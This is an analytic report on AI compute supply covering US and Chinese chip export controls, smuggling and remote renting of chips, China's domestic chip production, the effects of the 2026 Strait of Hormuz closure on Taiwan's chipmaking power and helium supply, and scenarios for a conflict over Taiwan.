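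Limits on chipmaking tools have been steadier. Japan and the Netherlands added their own in 2023, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

China has imposed export controls of its own. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025 it added licences for seven rare earth elements needed for strong magnets. That October it announced much wider rules, covering some foreign goods that contain only traces of Chinese rare earths. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, China suspended the October rules and the December 2024 ban for about a year. World sales of AI chips grew throughout, so any effect on AI compute was small.

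In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The controls would limit what Chinese companies can transfer abroad but would not directly reduce anyone's supply of chips.

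### Performance limits and the chips that fit under them

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the H100's links, kept its speed at AI arithmetic and sold the chip in China as the H800. In 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Most chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more then needed a licence, as did those above 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the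 H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9.

The H20 still had very fast memory, which matters a great deal for running trained AI models, so in April 2025 the government required a licence for any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated how far behind these limits put Chinese buyers by comparing the best chip Nvidia could legally export to China with Nvidia's fastest at the time, the B300, which has a TPP of about 56,000.

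| Best chip Nvidia could export | TPP | B300's lead in speed | B300's lead per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, under the 2025 rules | 2,370 | 23.6 times | 5.16 times |
| H200, after the December 2025 approval | 15,800 | 3.54 times | 2.57 times |

The gap per dollar is smaller because slower chips cost less, so a buyer can make up for some of the lost speed by buying more of them, though the extra chips need more electricity and more links. The calculation ignores memory and assumes that nobody smuggles chips and that China has no comparable chip of its own. It measures how strict the rules are and does not measure how much compute Chinese firms had.

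A fixed limit also gets stricter every year. If Nvidia's data centre chips kept getting faster at their past rate and the H200 remained the best legal chip, the 3.54-fold gap would exceed ninefold after two years. A fixed limit would slow growth in the chip performance legally available to the buyers it covers, but the government has moved the limits so often that legal access has gone up and down in steps.

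The H20 ban led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion in chips and purchase commitments. Nvidia also lost $2.5 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next quarter. Sales did not recover when the ban ended, because Beijing discouraged Chinese firms from buying the H20.

The US and China have also both limited sales of Nvidia's H200. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that a US official told Congress in July 2026 that exports to China so far had been "minimal". *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s the next month under its own import licences. Each company's US licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

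Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Chinese policy therefore caused some of Nvidia's lost sales, but sales figures alone cannot show what share.

### Stockpiling, smuggling and renting

Chinese firms often buy ahead of a new restriction. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and almost 50% in the first half of 2024, partly because chipmakers had ordered older lithography machines before Dutch limits took effect. Stockpiles hide a control's effect at first, and when they run out, the drop looks more sudden than it was.

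Firms also smuggle chips into China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

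Trade statistics suggest that smuggling is common. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds a mismatch of at least $11 billion for 2026 and estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Such mismatches can arise without smuggling, because some countries record where goods were made and others record where they were shipped from. The trade category also includes servers that are legal to export, but Nanos and colleagues point out that the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit is far too high for ordinary servers.

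For most of this period, a company outside China could legally buy Nvidia chips, install them in Malaysia, for example, and rent them to Chinese firms over the internet. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes one such company, Megaspeed of Singapore, which reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented some of them to Alibaba. US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China legally by November 2026.

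The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese AI firms get about 24% of their compute from chips rented abroad and about 22% from smuggled chips, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). The institute expects Chinese firms to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The 40,000 licensed H200s, each about as fast as an H100, are less than 1% of that, so the reversal of December 2025 added very little to China's compute.

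The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 750 H100s. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It aims to stop firms from getting around the limits on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

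### What China can make itself

China struggles to replace American chips because it lacks the best lithography machines, known as EUV, and is short of high-bandwidth memory. Without EUV machines, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC brought into volume production in 2018. US rules generally allow exports of HBM2, an early type of high-bandwidth memory, but restrict newer types. Chinese firms already make HBM2 and planned to ship HBM3 by 2026, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that Epoch AI considers the memory shortage the main obstacle to higher output.

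*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, generously assumes that Huawei's output rises from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. It estimates that even then, Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia would also sell more chips, each much faster than the last generation.

Other estimates are similar or lower. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's. Feith, of the Hudson Institute think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States will produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1% to 2% as many.

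### The world total: no visible mark

World sales of AI compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year through the H20 ban, its reversal and the approval of the H200. Neither the level of sales nor their growth rate shows a break that coincides with a rule change.

This is what we would expect if supply limited chip sales. Europe 2031 notes that chip producers are working at close to maximum capacity regardless of who buys the chips. If a Chinese firm cannot buy a chip, Nvidia can sell it to an American buyer, or use the same factory and memory capacity to make a similar one for that buyer. Nvidia's total revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter when the H20 ban began to $47 billion in the next quarter and $57 billion in the one after.

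The export controls are unlikely to have caused the sharp slowdown in sales growth after 2023, although it roughly coincided with the tighter rules of October 2023. Nvidia said at the time that China and the other affected countries accounted for 20% to 25% of its data centre revenue. Even permanently losing a quarter of sales, with no other buyers, would be a one-time drop that today's growth rate would make up in less than four months, so it would not keep growth down for years. The end of the first rush for chips after ChatGPT, and shortages of packaging and memory, explain the slowdown better.

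Chips barred from China can be redirected only while other buyers want them. If an AI downturn left factories with spare capacity, lost Chinese orders would reduce world output. Chips can also sit idle for a while, which could cause a small dip in the compute in use. After the November 2026 rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data centre operators there with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

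Export controls could slightly raise the world's total AI compute. If they lead China to build chip factories it would not otherwise have built, the new output adds to TSMC's. Huawei's computing power is under 4% of Nvidia's, so the effect is small so far.

### China's compute: a lower level, and perhaps slower growth

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute vary with the unit of measurement and the chips included. Europe 2031 puts the share at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts of power, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the world total, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This estimate includes rented and smuggled chips, which probably explains much of the difference from 5%.

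Estimates of how fast China's compute is growing also differ.

| Series | Period | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| World stock (Epoch AI) | To November 2026 | 2.6 times |
| China, official figures | To June 2026 | 2.8 times |
| Chinese firms, forecast made before the November rule (Institute for Progress) | 2027 | 1.9 times |

China's industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the equivalent of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. The two figures imply growth of only 37% in six months, or about 90% a year. But they come from different government bodies, so the apparent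 slowdown may not be real.

A level shift best describes the change in China's compute up to mid-2026. Chinese firms had far less compute than American ones, but China's total seems to have grown about as fast as the world's. The H20 ban was a sudden stop in one source of supply, but Huawei's chips, smuggling and rented compute made up for much of it. The forecast for 2027 is a slope change, with China's compute growing more slowly than the world's.

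The November 2026 rule could add to the gap. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese firms' rented compute to rise from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If they lost all of it and found no substitute, they would have 3.6 million instead of 4.6 million at the end of 2026, and 6 million instead of 8.8 million at the end of 2027. At the forecast growth rate, that would put them about four and a half months behind at the end of 2026 and seven months behind a year later. The actual loss should be smaller, because the rule exempts some recommendation systems, such as those for online shopping, and some data centres will get licences.

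It is hard to say how much of the gap the controls explain, because other causes acted at the same time. Nvidia's annual revenue from China and Hong Kong rose from $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, while China's share of its sales fell from 26% to 13%. Controls reduced what China could buy, but American technology companies were also spending far more on AI than Chinese ones, and probably would have done so anyway. Beijing's limits on H20 and H200 purchases also contributed, though China might not have imposed them if Washington had never restricted chips. There is no comparable country with an AI industry like China's that didn't face the controls, so any estimate of their effect depends on a guess about what Chinese firms would have bought without them.

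### Do controls slow China down or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls can point to China's low chip output and to recent statements by its AI firms. In November 2026 Tencent said its next AI model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly for a year before returning to its previous pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). If that forecast is right, Alibaba will suffer a level shift, in which its cloud business stays smaller than it would have been but grows as fast as before. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to compute abroad. Because the delays were announced within weeks of the new rule, they probably also reflect older shortages, and companies may find it convenient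 to blame Washington.

The largest computing sites show the same gap. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

Critics, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that controls push China to develop its own chips and make America lose a market it could have kept dependent on its technology. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. After the H20 ban, Huawei became the leading source, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Huawei has moved up the release of its next training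 chip by three quarters, to early 2027. But a larger share of a restricted market is weak evidence of faster progress. Huawei would have gained share when Nvidia's sales stopped even if it had made no more chips than planned, and China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022.

Chinese AI models offer stronger evidence for the critics. The United States has roughly 16 times as much compute for training AI, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to the Institute for Progress. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a 16-fold gap is about 21 months of growth. Chinese developers seem to have made up most of that by using compute more efficiently and by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In written testimony to Congress, Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency partly to its limited access to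 compute. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as American firms crack down on distillation.

Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the performance gap to close, citing Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from spreading during the industrial revolution. But Soviet computing stayed years behind under Western controls, which were only one cause of the lag.

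The disagreement is largely about whether tighter controls would speed up China's own production. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two American policies.

| US policy | 2030 gap if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030 gap if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
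| Strict enforcement on chips, smuggling and renting | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given growth in Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves a larger gap, and Rhodium Group estimates that it would double the gap to 12 times in 2027. But if strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow fast while looser rules keep it slow, the 2030 gap is five times under either policy, and the lead gained from the controls would have been temporary. This is the critics' strongest case, and it requires China to overcome its shortages of memory and lithography within about four years. Public money alone may not be enough to do that, as with South Korea's photoresist.

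## What did the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz do to chips and data centres?

The war that closed the Strait of Hormuz at the end of February 2026 threatened chip production, whereas export controls mostly affect who gets chips. Taiwan and South Korea import gas for power and helium for chipmaking from the Persian Gulf, but their chip factories kept running, and sales of AI chips stayed on trend at least until the middle of the year. Most of the cost fell on taxpayers, other gas importers and less profitable users of helium.

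### Nine months of closure

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February. Iran responded by threatening and attacking ships in the strait, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and most traffic stopped. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas chilled for transport by ship, had passed through the strait. On 19 March Iranian strikes destroyed two of the 14 production units at Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest LNG plant. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) reports that this cut Qatar's export capacity by about 17%, and that the state company QatarEnergy expected repairs to take three to five years.

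Qatar lost far more than 17% of its exports, because the undamaged units had almost no way to ship their gas. From April to September its exports were almost 90% lower than a year earlier, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Ras Laffan LNG* (2026).

The crisis lasted longer than expected. Few ships returned after a ceasefire on 8 April. During talks in June, a source told Reuters that QatarEnergy's undamaged LNG units could reach full output within a month (gCaptain, 2026, *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month*). Taiwan's state gas importer, CPC, hoped to receive Qatari cargoes from early September (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). But the June deal broke down, the United States reimposed a blockade of Iranian ports in mid-July, and by mid-August traffic had nearly stopped (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Hormuz traffic slows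 further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*).

In September Qatar began exporting again in old tankers, which often sailed with their transponders off and passed their cargo to other ships in the Gulf of Oman. By late November it was shipping about half as much LNG as before the war (Abdulhameed, 2026, *Qatar’s LNG exports hit highest level since start of Middle East war*). The strait was still dangerous. *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a count of 33 strikes on commercial ships in November. The 6% in its title understates traffic because it leaves out ships that hide their position. Qatar now expects the destroyed units to restart by mid-2029 (Cabral, 2026, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*).

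European gas cost 32 euros per megawatt-hour the day before the war. It reached almost 104 euros at the end of October and was still about 88 some weeks later, according to Shipping Tribune's *Qatar’s LNG Recovery Falls Short as Winter Gas Demand Rises*. Asian LNG prices more than doubled.

### Why expensive power did not stop the factories

In April, when gas prices had risen about 70%, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) argued that a long closure would probably not interrupt AI chip production, because chipmakers spend little on energy compared with what they earn.

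TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price of NT$3.81 (about 12 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, that cost about $3 billion, or roughly 3% of TSMC's revenue of about $90 billion. Epoch AI puts the company's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, at more than 50%. The table shows how far power prices would have to rise to use up a 50% margin if TSMC absorbed the whole increase.

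| Price of power | Yearly bill | Share of revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 price | $3 billion | 3% | 50% |
| 70% higher | $5 billion | 6% | 48% |
| 3 times | $9 billion | 10% | 43% |
| 10 times | $30 billion | 33% | 20% |
| 16 times | $48 billion | 53% | None |

Even at 16 times the price, TSMC might keep its factories open, because it has already paid for the buildings and machines that make up much of its remaining cost. It could also charge more. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a GPU for $40,000 and pays about $10,000 of that to suppliers, mainly TSMC. If power accounts for 3% of the $10,000, doubling its price adds $300, less than 1% of what the buyer pays.

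Gas prices later rose much more than 70%. Epoch AI had cited an Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimate that a one-year closure could almost quadruple European prices, and the October peak came fairly close to that. This hardly weakens the argument, because gas is only one of the fuels that Taiwan burns for power, and even if the price of all its electricity had tripled, TSMC would still have had a margin of around 43%.

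In April the price of gas for Taiwan's power stations rose by about 42%, but the government said it would not pass this on to electricity consumers, so TSMC did not have to pay anything like three times as much. Taipower, the state electricity company, expected its 2026 fuel costs to rise by more than NT$120 billion ($3.77 billion), according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026). That increase is more than TSMC's whole power bill in 2024. CPC expected another $6.5 billion in extra costs by the summer, according to Simorre. The government also proposed a $19.8 billion package, with nearly 70% for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*.

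If Taipower had passed its extra fuel cost on to customers in proportion to their electricity use, TSMC's share would have been about $300 million, or 0.3% of its 2024 revenue. TSMC could easily have paid that, but the state absorbed the cost, so the crisis did not test TSMC's ability to absorb high power prices.

### When power is missing rather than expensive

The cost argument holds only if power is available at some price. On an average day in 2024, TSMC used about $8 million of electricity and had about $250 million in revenue. It would therefore pay a great deal to avoid a blackout, but paying more would not help if the grid did not have enough power.

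An input's small share of costs can understate the damage from losing it. Economists often estimate the effect of losing some of an input by multiplying the loss by the input's share of costs or revenue. By that rule, a 10% cut in power would lower TSMC's output by about 0.3%. The rule works for small losses of inputs that firms can replace. A chip factory has no substitute for electricity, so a 10% cut could lower output by 10%. The drop could be larger because interruptions also ruin wafers in process.

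Taiwan looked vulnerable to such a shortage because LNG fuelled nearly 48% of its electricity in 2025 and its tanks hold only about 11 days' supply. The tanks would run out in 11 days only if every shipment stopped, though many people took that figure as the time Taiwan had left. Qatar supplied about 34% of Taiwan's LNG. If Taiwan had lost all of that and replaced none of it, the stock could have covered the gap for about 32 days, and by then ships could have arrived from elsewhere.

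CPC bought gas cargoes from the United States, Australia and other producers, including some that had been on their way to Japan and South Korea. Simorre reports that Taiwan coordinated this with those countries, which wanted chip production to continue. By early April the government had secured enough gas for April and May. It also asked a coal-fired plant to generate more power. Two idle coal units at the Hsingda power station were in reserve and could produce 2.1 gigawatts, about three-quarters of TSMC's average demand.

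Without replacement cargoes or extra coal, Taiwan would have lost about 16% of its electricity, twice as much as TSMC uses. To keep TSMC fully supplied, everyone else would have had to cut their use by about 17%. Epoch AI suspected that the government would ration other businesses first, which is plausible given how much the economy depends on chips, but officials never had to make that choice. In late July, after the war spread to the Red Sea, Taiwan brought its winter fuel planning forward, although domestic supply was stable (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*).

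Taiwan avoided rationing because other producers had gas to sell and ships could still reach its ports. A blockade of Taiwan would keep those ships out, making its 11-day gas reserve much more important.

### Helium

Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and find leaks, and they have no practical substitute. Producers extract it from natural gas, so the halt at Ras Laffan stopped Qatar's helium along with its LNG. Qatar had supplied about 63 million cubic metres a year, or 35% of the world total, according to EPRINC's *Strait of Hormuz Closure* (2026). Helium prices had doubled by late March.

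Taiwan was more exposed than any other major buyer. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) found that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports, which are mostly helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Qatar's supply was cheap, and Taiwan's chipmakers came to depend on it while the world was becoming dependent on their AI chips.

Worldwide, enough helium remained to supply chipmakers if they outbid other buyers. Without Qatar, about 119 million cubic metres a year was still available. EPRINC estimates that factories making chips, flat screens and fibre-optic cable use 17% of the world's helium, about 31 million cubic metres. Epoch AI cites 24% for chips alone, or about 44 million. On either estimate, the remaining supply was roughly three to four times what chipmakers needed. If they got all of it, other users, such as hospitals with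 MRI scanners, would have had over 40% less helium than before, unless stocks or new production filled the gap.

Large chipmakers had also prepared. TSMC expanded its helium recycling after a shortage in 2021 and now recovers 80% to 90%, according to figures Simorre obtained from a Taiwanese research institute. A factory that recovers 85% of its helium buys only 15 units for every 100 it uses, so it needs far fewer shipments to replace a lost supplier. South Korea said in the spring that it had enough helium in reserve to last through June.

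Suppliers then redirected their gas. By July the United States was the largest source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*), even though China had temporarily banned its own exports. Helium stayed expensive. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its prices by an average of more than 30% from July (DIGITIMES, 2026, *China moves to build helium reserve*).

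Smaller chipmakers had a harder time than TSMC. An economist at the same Taiwanese institute told Simorre in April that firms making older, cheaper chips faced longer delivery times and shrinking margins, and many of them cannot recycle helium. In the United States, one of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, limited how much Polar could buy, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). This fits the view that high margins protect a company, but recycling and larger stocks may explain as much of the difference.

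### Power for data centres

AI data centres use much more electricity than the factories that make their chips, but most of these data centres are in places where the gas shock had little effect. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, produces more gas than it burns. Its LNG export plants were already running at full capacity before the war, so foreign buyers could not bid up US gas prices, which were stable in April. China gets only 3% of its electricity from gas.

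Owners of existing data centres elsewhere had little reason to switch them off. Power for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, while renting the chip out brings in over $15,000. Even if the power cost tripled, it would take only about a fifth of the rent, so an owner who had already bought the chip would earn more by running it than by leaving it idle.

Planned data centres are more sensitive than existing ones, because their builders have not yet spent the money. Epoch AI estimated that an energy shock raising total costs by 10% to 20% could make developers cancel some projects in Europe and Asia, especially smaller cloud companies with thin margins. Such cancellations might not reduce global chip sales. If a developer dropped a site in Germany and an American company bought the chips instead, global AI compute would be unchanged, although finding American sites with grid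 connections might take longer.

### The Gulf's data centres and money

In March, Iranian drones and missiles also hit Oracle and Amazon data centres in the Gulf states, and Amazon's customers lost some services. These sites did not specialise in AI. Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a huge AI data centre under construction for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates.

Stargate UAE is planned to have more than 1 gigawatt of capacity at first and 5 gigawatts eventually. Losing the first gigawatt would have removed the equivalent of about 3% of the world's AI data centre capacity at the start of 2026, which was about 30 gigawatts. The full 5 gigawatts would be little more than 1% of the 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 projects for 2031. Epoch AI's analyst doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than a tenth of the world's AI data centres, whatever happened in the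 war. The war may do more damage to future plans, if investors come to see the region as unsafe.

Epoch AI considered Gulf investment the part of the AI industry most at risk. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait and Qatar have sovereign wealth funds worth a combined $5 trillion or more, and their income comes largely from oil and gas. Gulf investors were reportedly putting tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, while the industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year. If $50 billion of Gulf money disappeared and nobody replaced it, that spending would be about 5% lower. With sales of computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, a 5% cut is about three weeks of growth.

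The loss would matter more to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rely on outside investors, than to Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which can pay for much of their building from their own profits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in a leaked memo that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest.

Gulf oil income fell less than might be expected from the closure. Tankers sailed with their transponders off, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE had pipelines that bypass the strait. In September, oil flows from the Gulf countries other than Iran were at 81% of their pre-war level, according to one shipping analyst cited in Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026). After attacks increased in October, crude exports through the strait were about 40% below normal. Higher oil prices offset part of the income lost from lower volumes. Qatar, which depends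 on gas, did much worse, and the International Monetary Fund estimated that its economy could shrink by 15.6% in 2026.

### How the forecasts turned out

Some early forecasts were alarming. Around the start of April, heise's *Blocked Strait of Hormuz* reported warnings that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix could struggle to keep production running. ORF Middle East expected a lack of helium to worsen the memory shortage. In June, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called helium an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*).

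The less alarming forecasts were closer to what happened. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) argued in late April that chipmakers would outbid other industries for helium and that the AI boom would continue. TSMC told Simorre that month that it saw "no significant impact at this stage". In November the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had heard of no chipmaker closing a plant. She could have missed small cutbacks, but a long stoppage at TSMC or SK Hynix would have been major news.

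Oxford Economics had expected that if the war dragged on, the strain on chipmakers would grow and a single missing input could stop a whole production line. The war did drag on, but the strain seems to have eased as chipmakers found new suppliers. Gas prices, however, reached their highest point in the eighth month.

Other warnings were about events that never happened, so the outcome doesn't test them. In July Pat Gelsinger, a former Intel chief executive, warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry replied that its chip supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry was right about 2026, when Taiwan lost one large supplier and replaced it, but Gelsinger was warning about an actual interruption of the island's energy supply.

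Memory prices cannot show whether a helium shortage reduced production, because demand from AI data centres had been pushing prices up steeply since before the war. A modest loss of output would be hard to detect in that rise.

AI chip sales so far are a limited test of whether the closure cut output. Juniewicz and You's estimate of 2.5-fold annual growth uses data only up to about the middle of 2026. A chip ships roughly 16 weeks after a factory makes its processor, so most chips sold by the end of July contained processors made before mid-April. Those sales reflect only about the first six weeks of the closure, when chipmakers still had stocks of helium. Sales from the second half of the year will be better evidence, but they will not show small losses. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, a 10% cut in output would put them only about six weeks behind trend, which quarterly estimates could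 easily miss.

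## What would a conflict over Taiwan do to the growth of AI compute?

A conflict over Taiwan could set back the growth of AI compute by anywhere from a few weeks to several years, depending mostly on how long chip exports stopped and whether the chip factories and their engineers survived. When the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off about a third of Taiwan's gas, ships brought replacements from elsewhere and the factories kept running. In a conflict over Taiwan, gas shipments might not get in, finished chips might not get out, and the factories might not survive.

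### How much of the work happens in Taiwan

Most writers say Taiwan makes 90% or more of the world's most advanced chips. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) puts TSMC's share above 90%. Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, gives Taiwan 92% of the capacity for the most advanced processors. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) dates the 92% figure to 2019. That was about five years before TSMC began volume production in Arizona, so Taiwan's current share is probably somewhat lower.

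Chip plants outside Taiwan are growing from a small base. TSMC said in 2022 that its first two Arizona factories would together make over 600,000 wafers a year, about 3.5% of its 2024 capacity of roughly 17 million. It has since enlarged its plans, and expects Arizona eventually to hold about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs* describes TSMC's foreign factories as already running in high volume. Samsung makes leading-edge processors in South Korea, but it earned only about 7% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, a tenth of TSMC's share. Intel started volume production on its most advanced process in Arizona in late 2025, mostly for its own processors.

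President Trump expects the United States to have half of all chip manufacturing by 2029. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, casts doubt on whether the new plants will be ready in time to matter, partly because Arizona is short of labour and water.

Packaging may be the harder step to replace. As of early 2026, processors made in Arizona had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. AI chip designers already use over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity, so if the Taiwanese lines stopped, they could gain little capacity by outbidding other buyers. Taiwanese firms also supply much of the hardware around the chip. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

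### Quarantine and blockade

CSIS, a Washington think tank, defines a quarantine as an operation in which law enforcement, mainly the coast guard, controls traffic to Taiwan. In a blockade, the military cuts off most of that traffic. In an invasion, Chinese troops land on the island. China could also use any kind of pressure to win a settlement that sends it more of Taiwan's chips.

| | What stops | Factories afterwards |
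|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Some shipping, for days or weeks | Intact |
| Blockade | Fuel, materials, spare parts, visiting engineers, chip exports | Intact, but perhaps idle for months |
| Invasion | All of these, and probably the factories | Damaged, disabled or short of staff |
| Settlement | Nothing, but some chips go to other buyers | Running |

In the smaller of two quarantine scenarios from CSIS, China tells ships bound for Taiwan to file customs declarations with Chinese authorities, boards those that refuse, and starts to withdraw after about a week. The larger one lasts a little over two weeks. Neither cuts Taiwan off completely. Even if every Taiwanese AI chip line stopped for those two weeks, the growth of AI compute would be delayed by only about two weeks.

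A quarantine aimed at fuel would be more dangerous, because Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. Singleton and Montgomery, in a report covered by Fox News, estimate that an "energy quarantine" could halve the island's power generation within weeks. The government would then have to choose between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers. No such quarantine has begun, and Vigil Consilium's *Taiwan Strait weekly brief* (2026) recorded no boardings or inspections in the last week of November.

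*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), the most detailed study of a blockade, draws on 26 CSIS war games set in 2028. In its initial calculation, which assumes that nothing gets through, electricity falls to 20% of normal in week nine, when coal runs out, and to 16% in week 26, when oil does (CSIS, *Report Launch*, 2025). At 20%, there is only enough power for emergency services, and all manufacturing stops, including chipmaking (Defense News, *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns*, 2025). With larger fuel stocks and other preparations made beforehand, Taiwan would still have 80% of its power in week eight.

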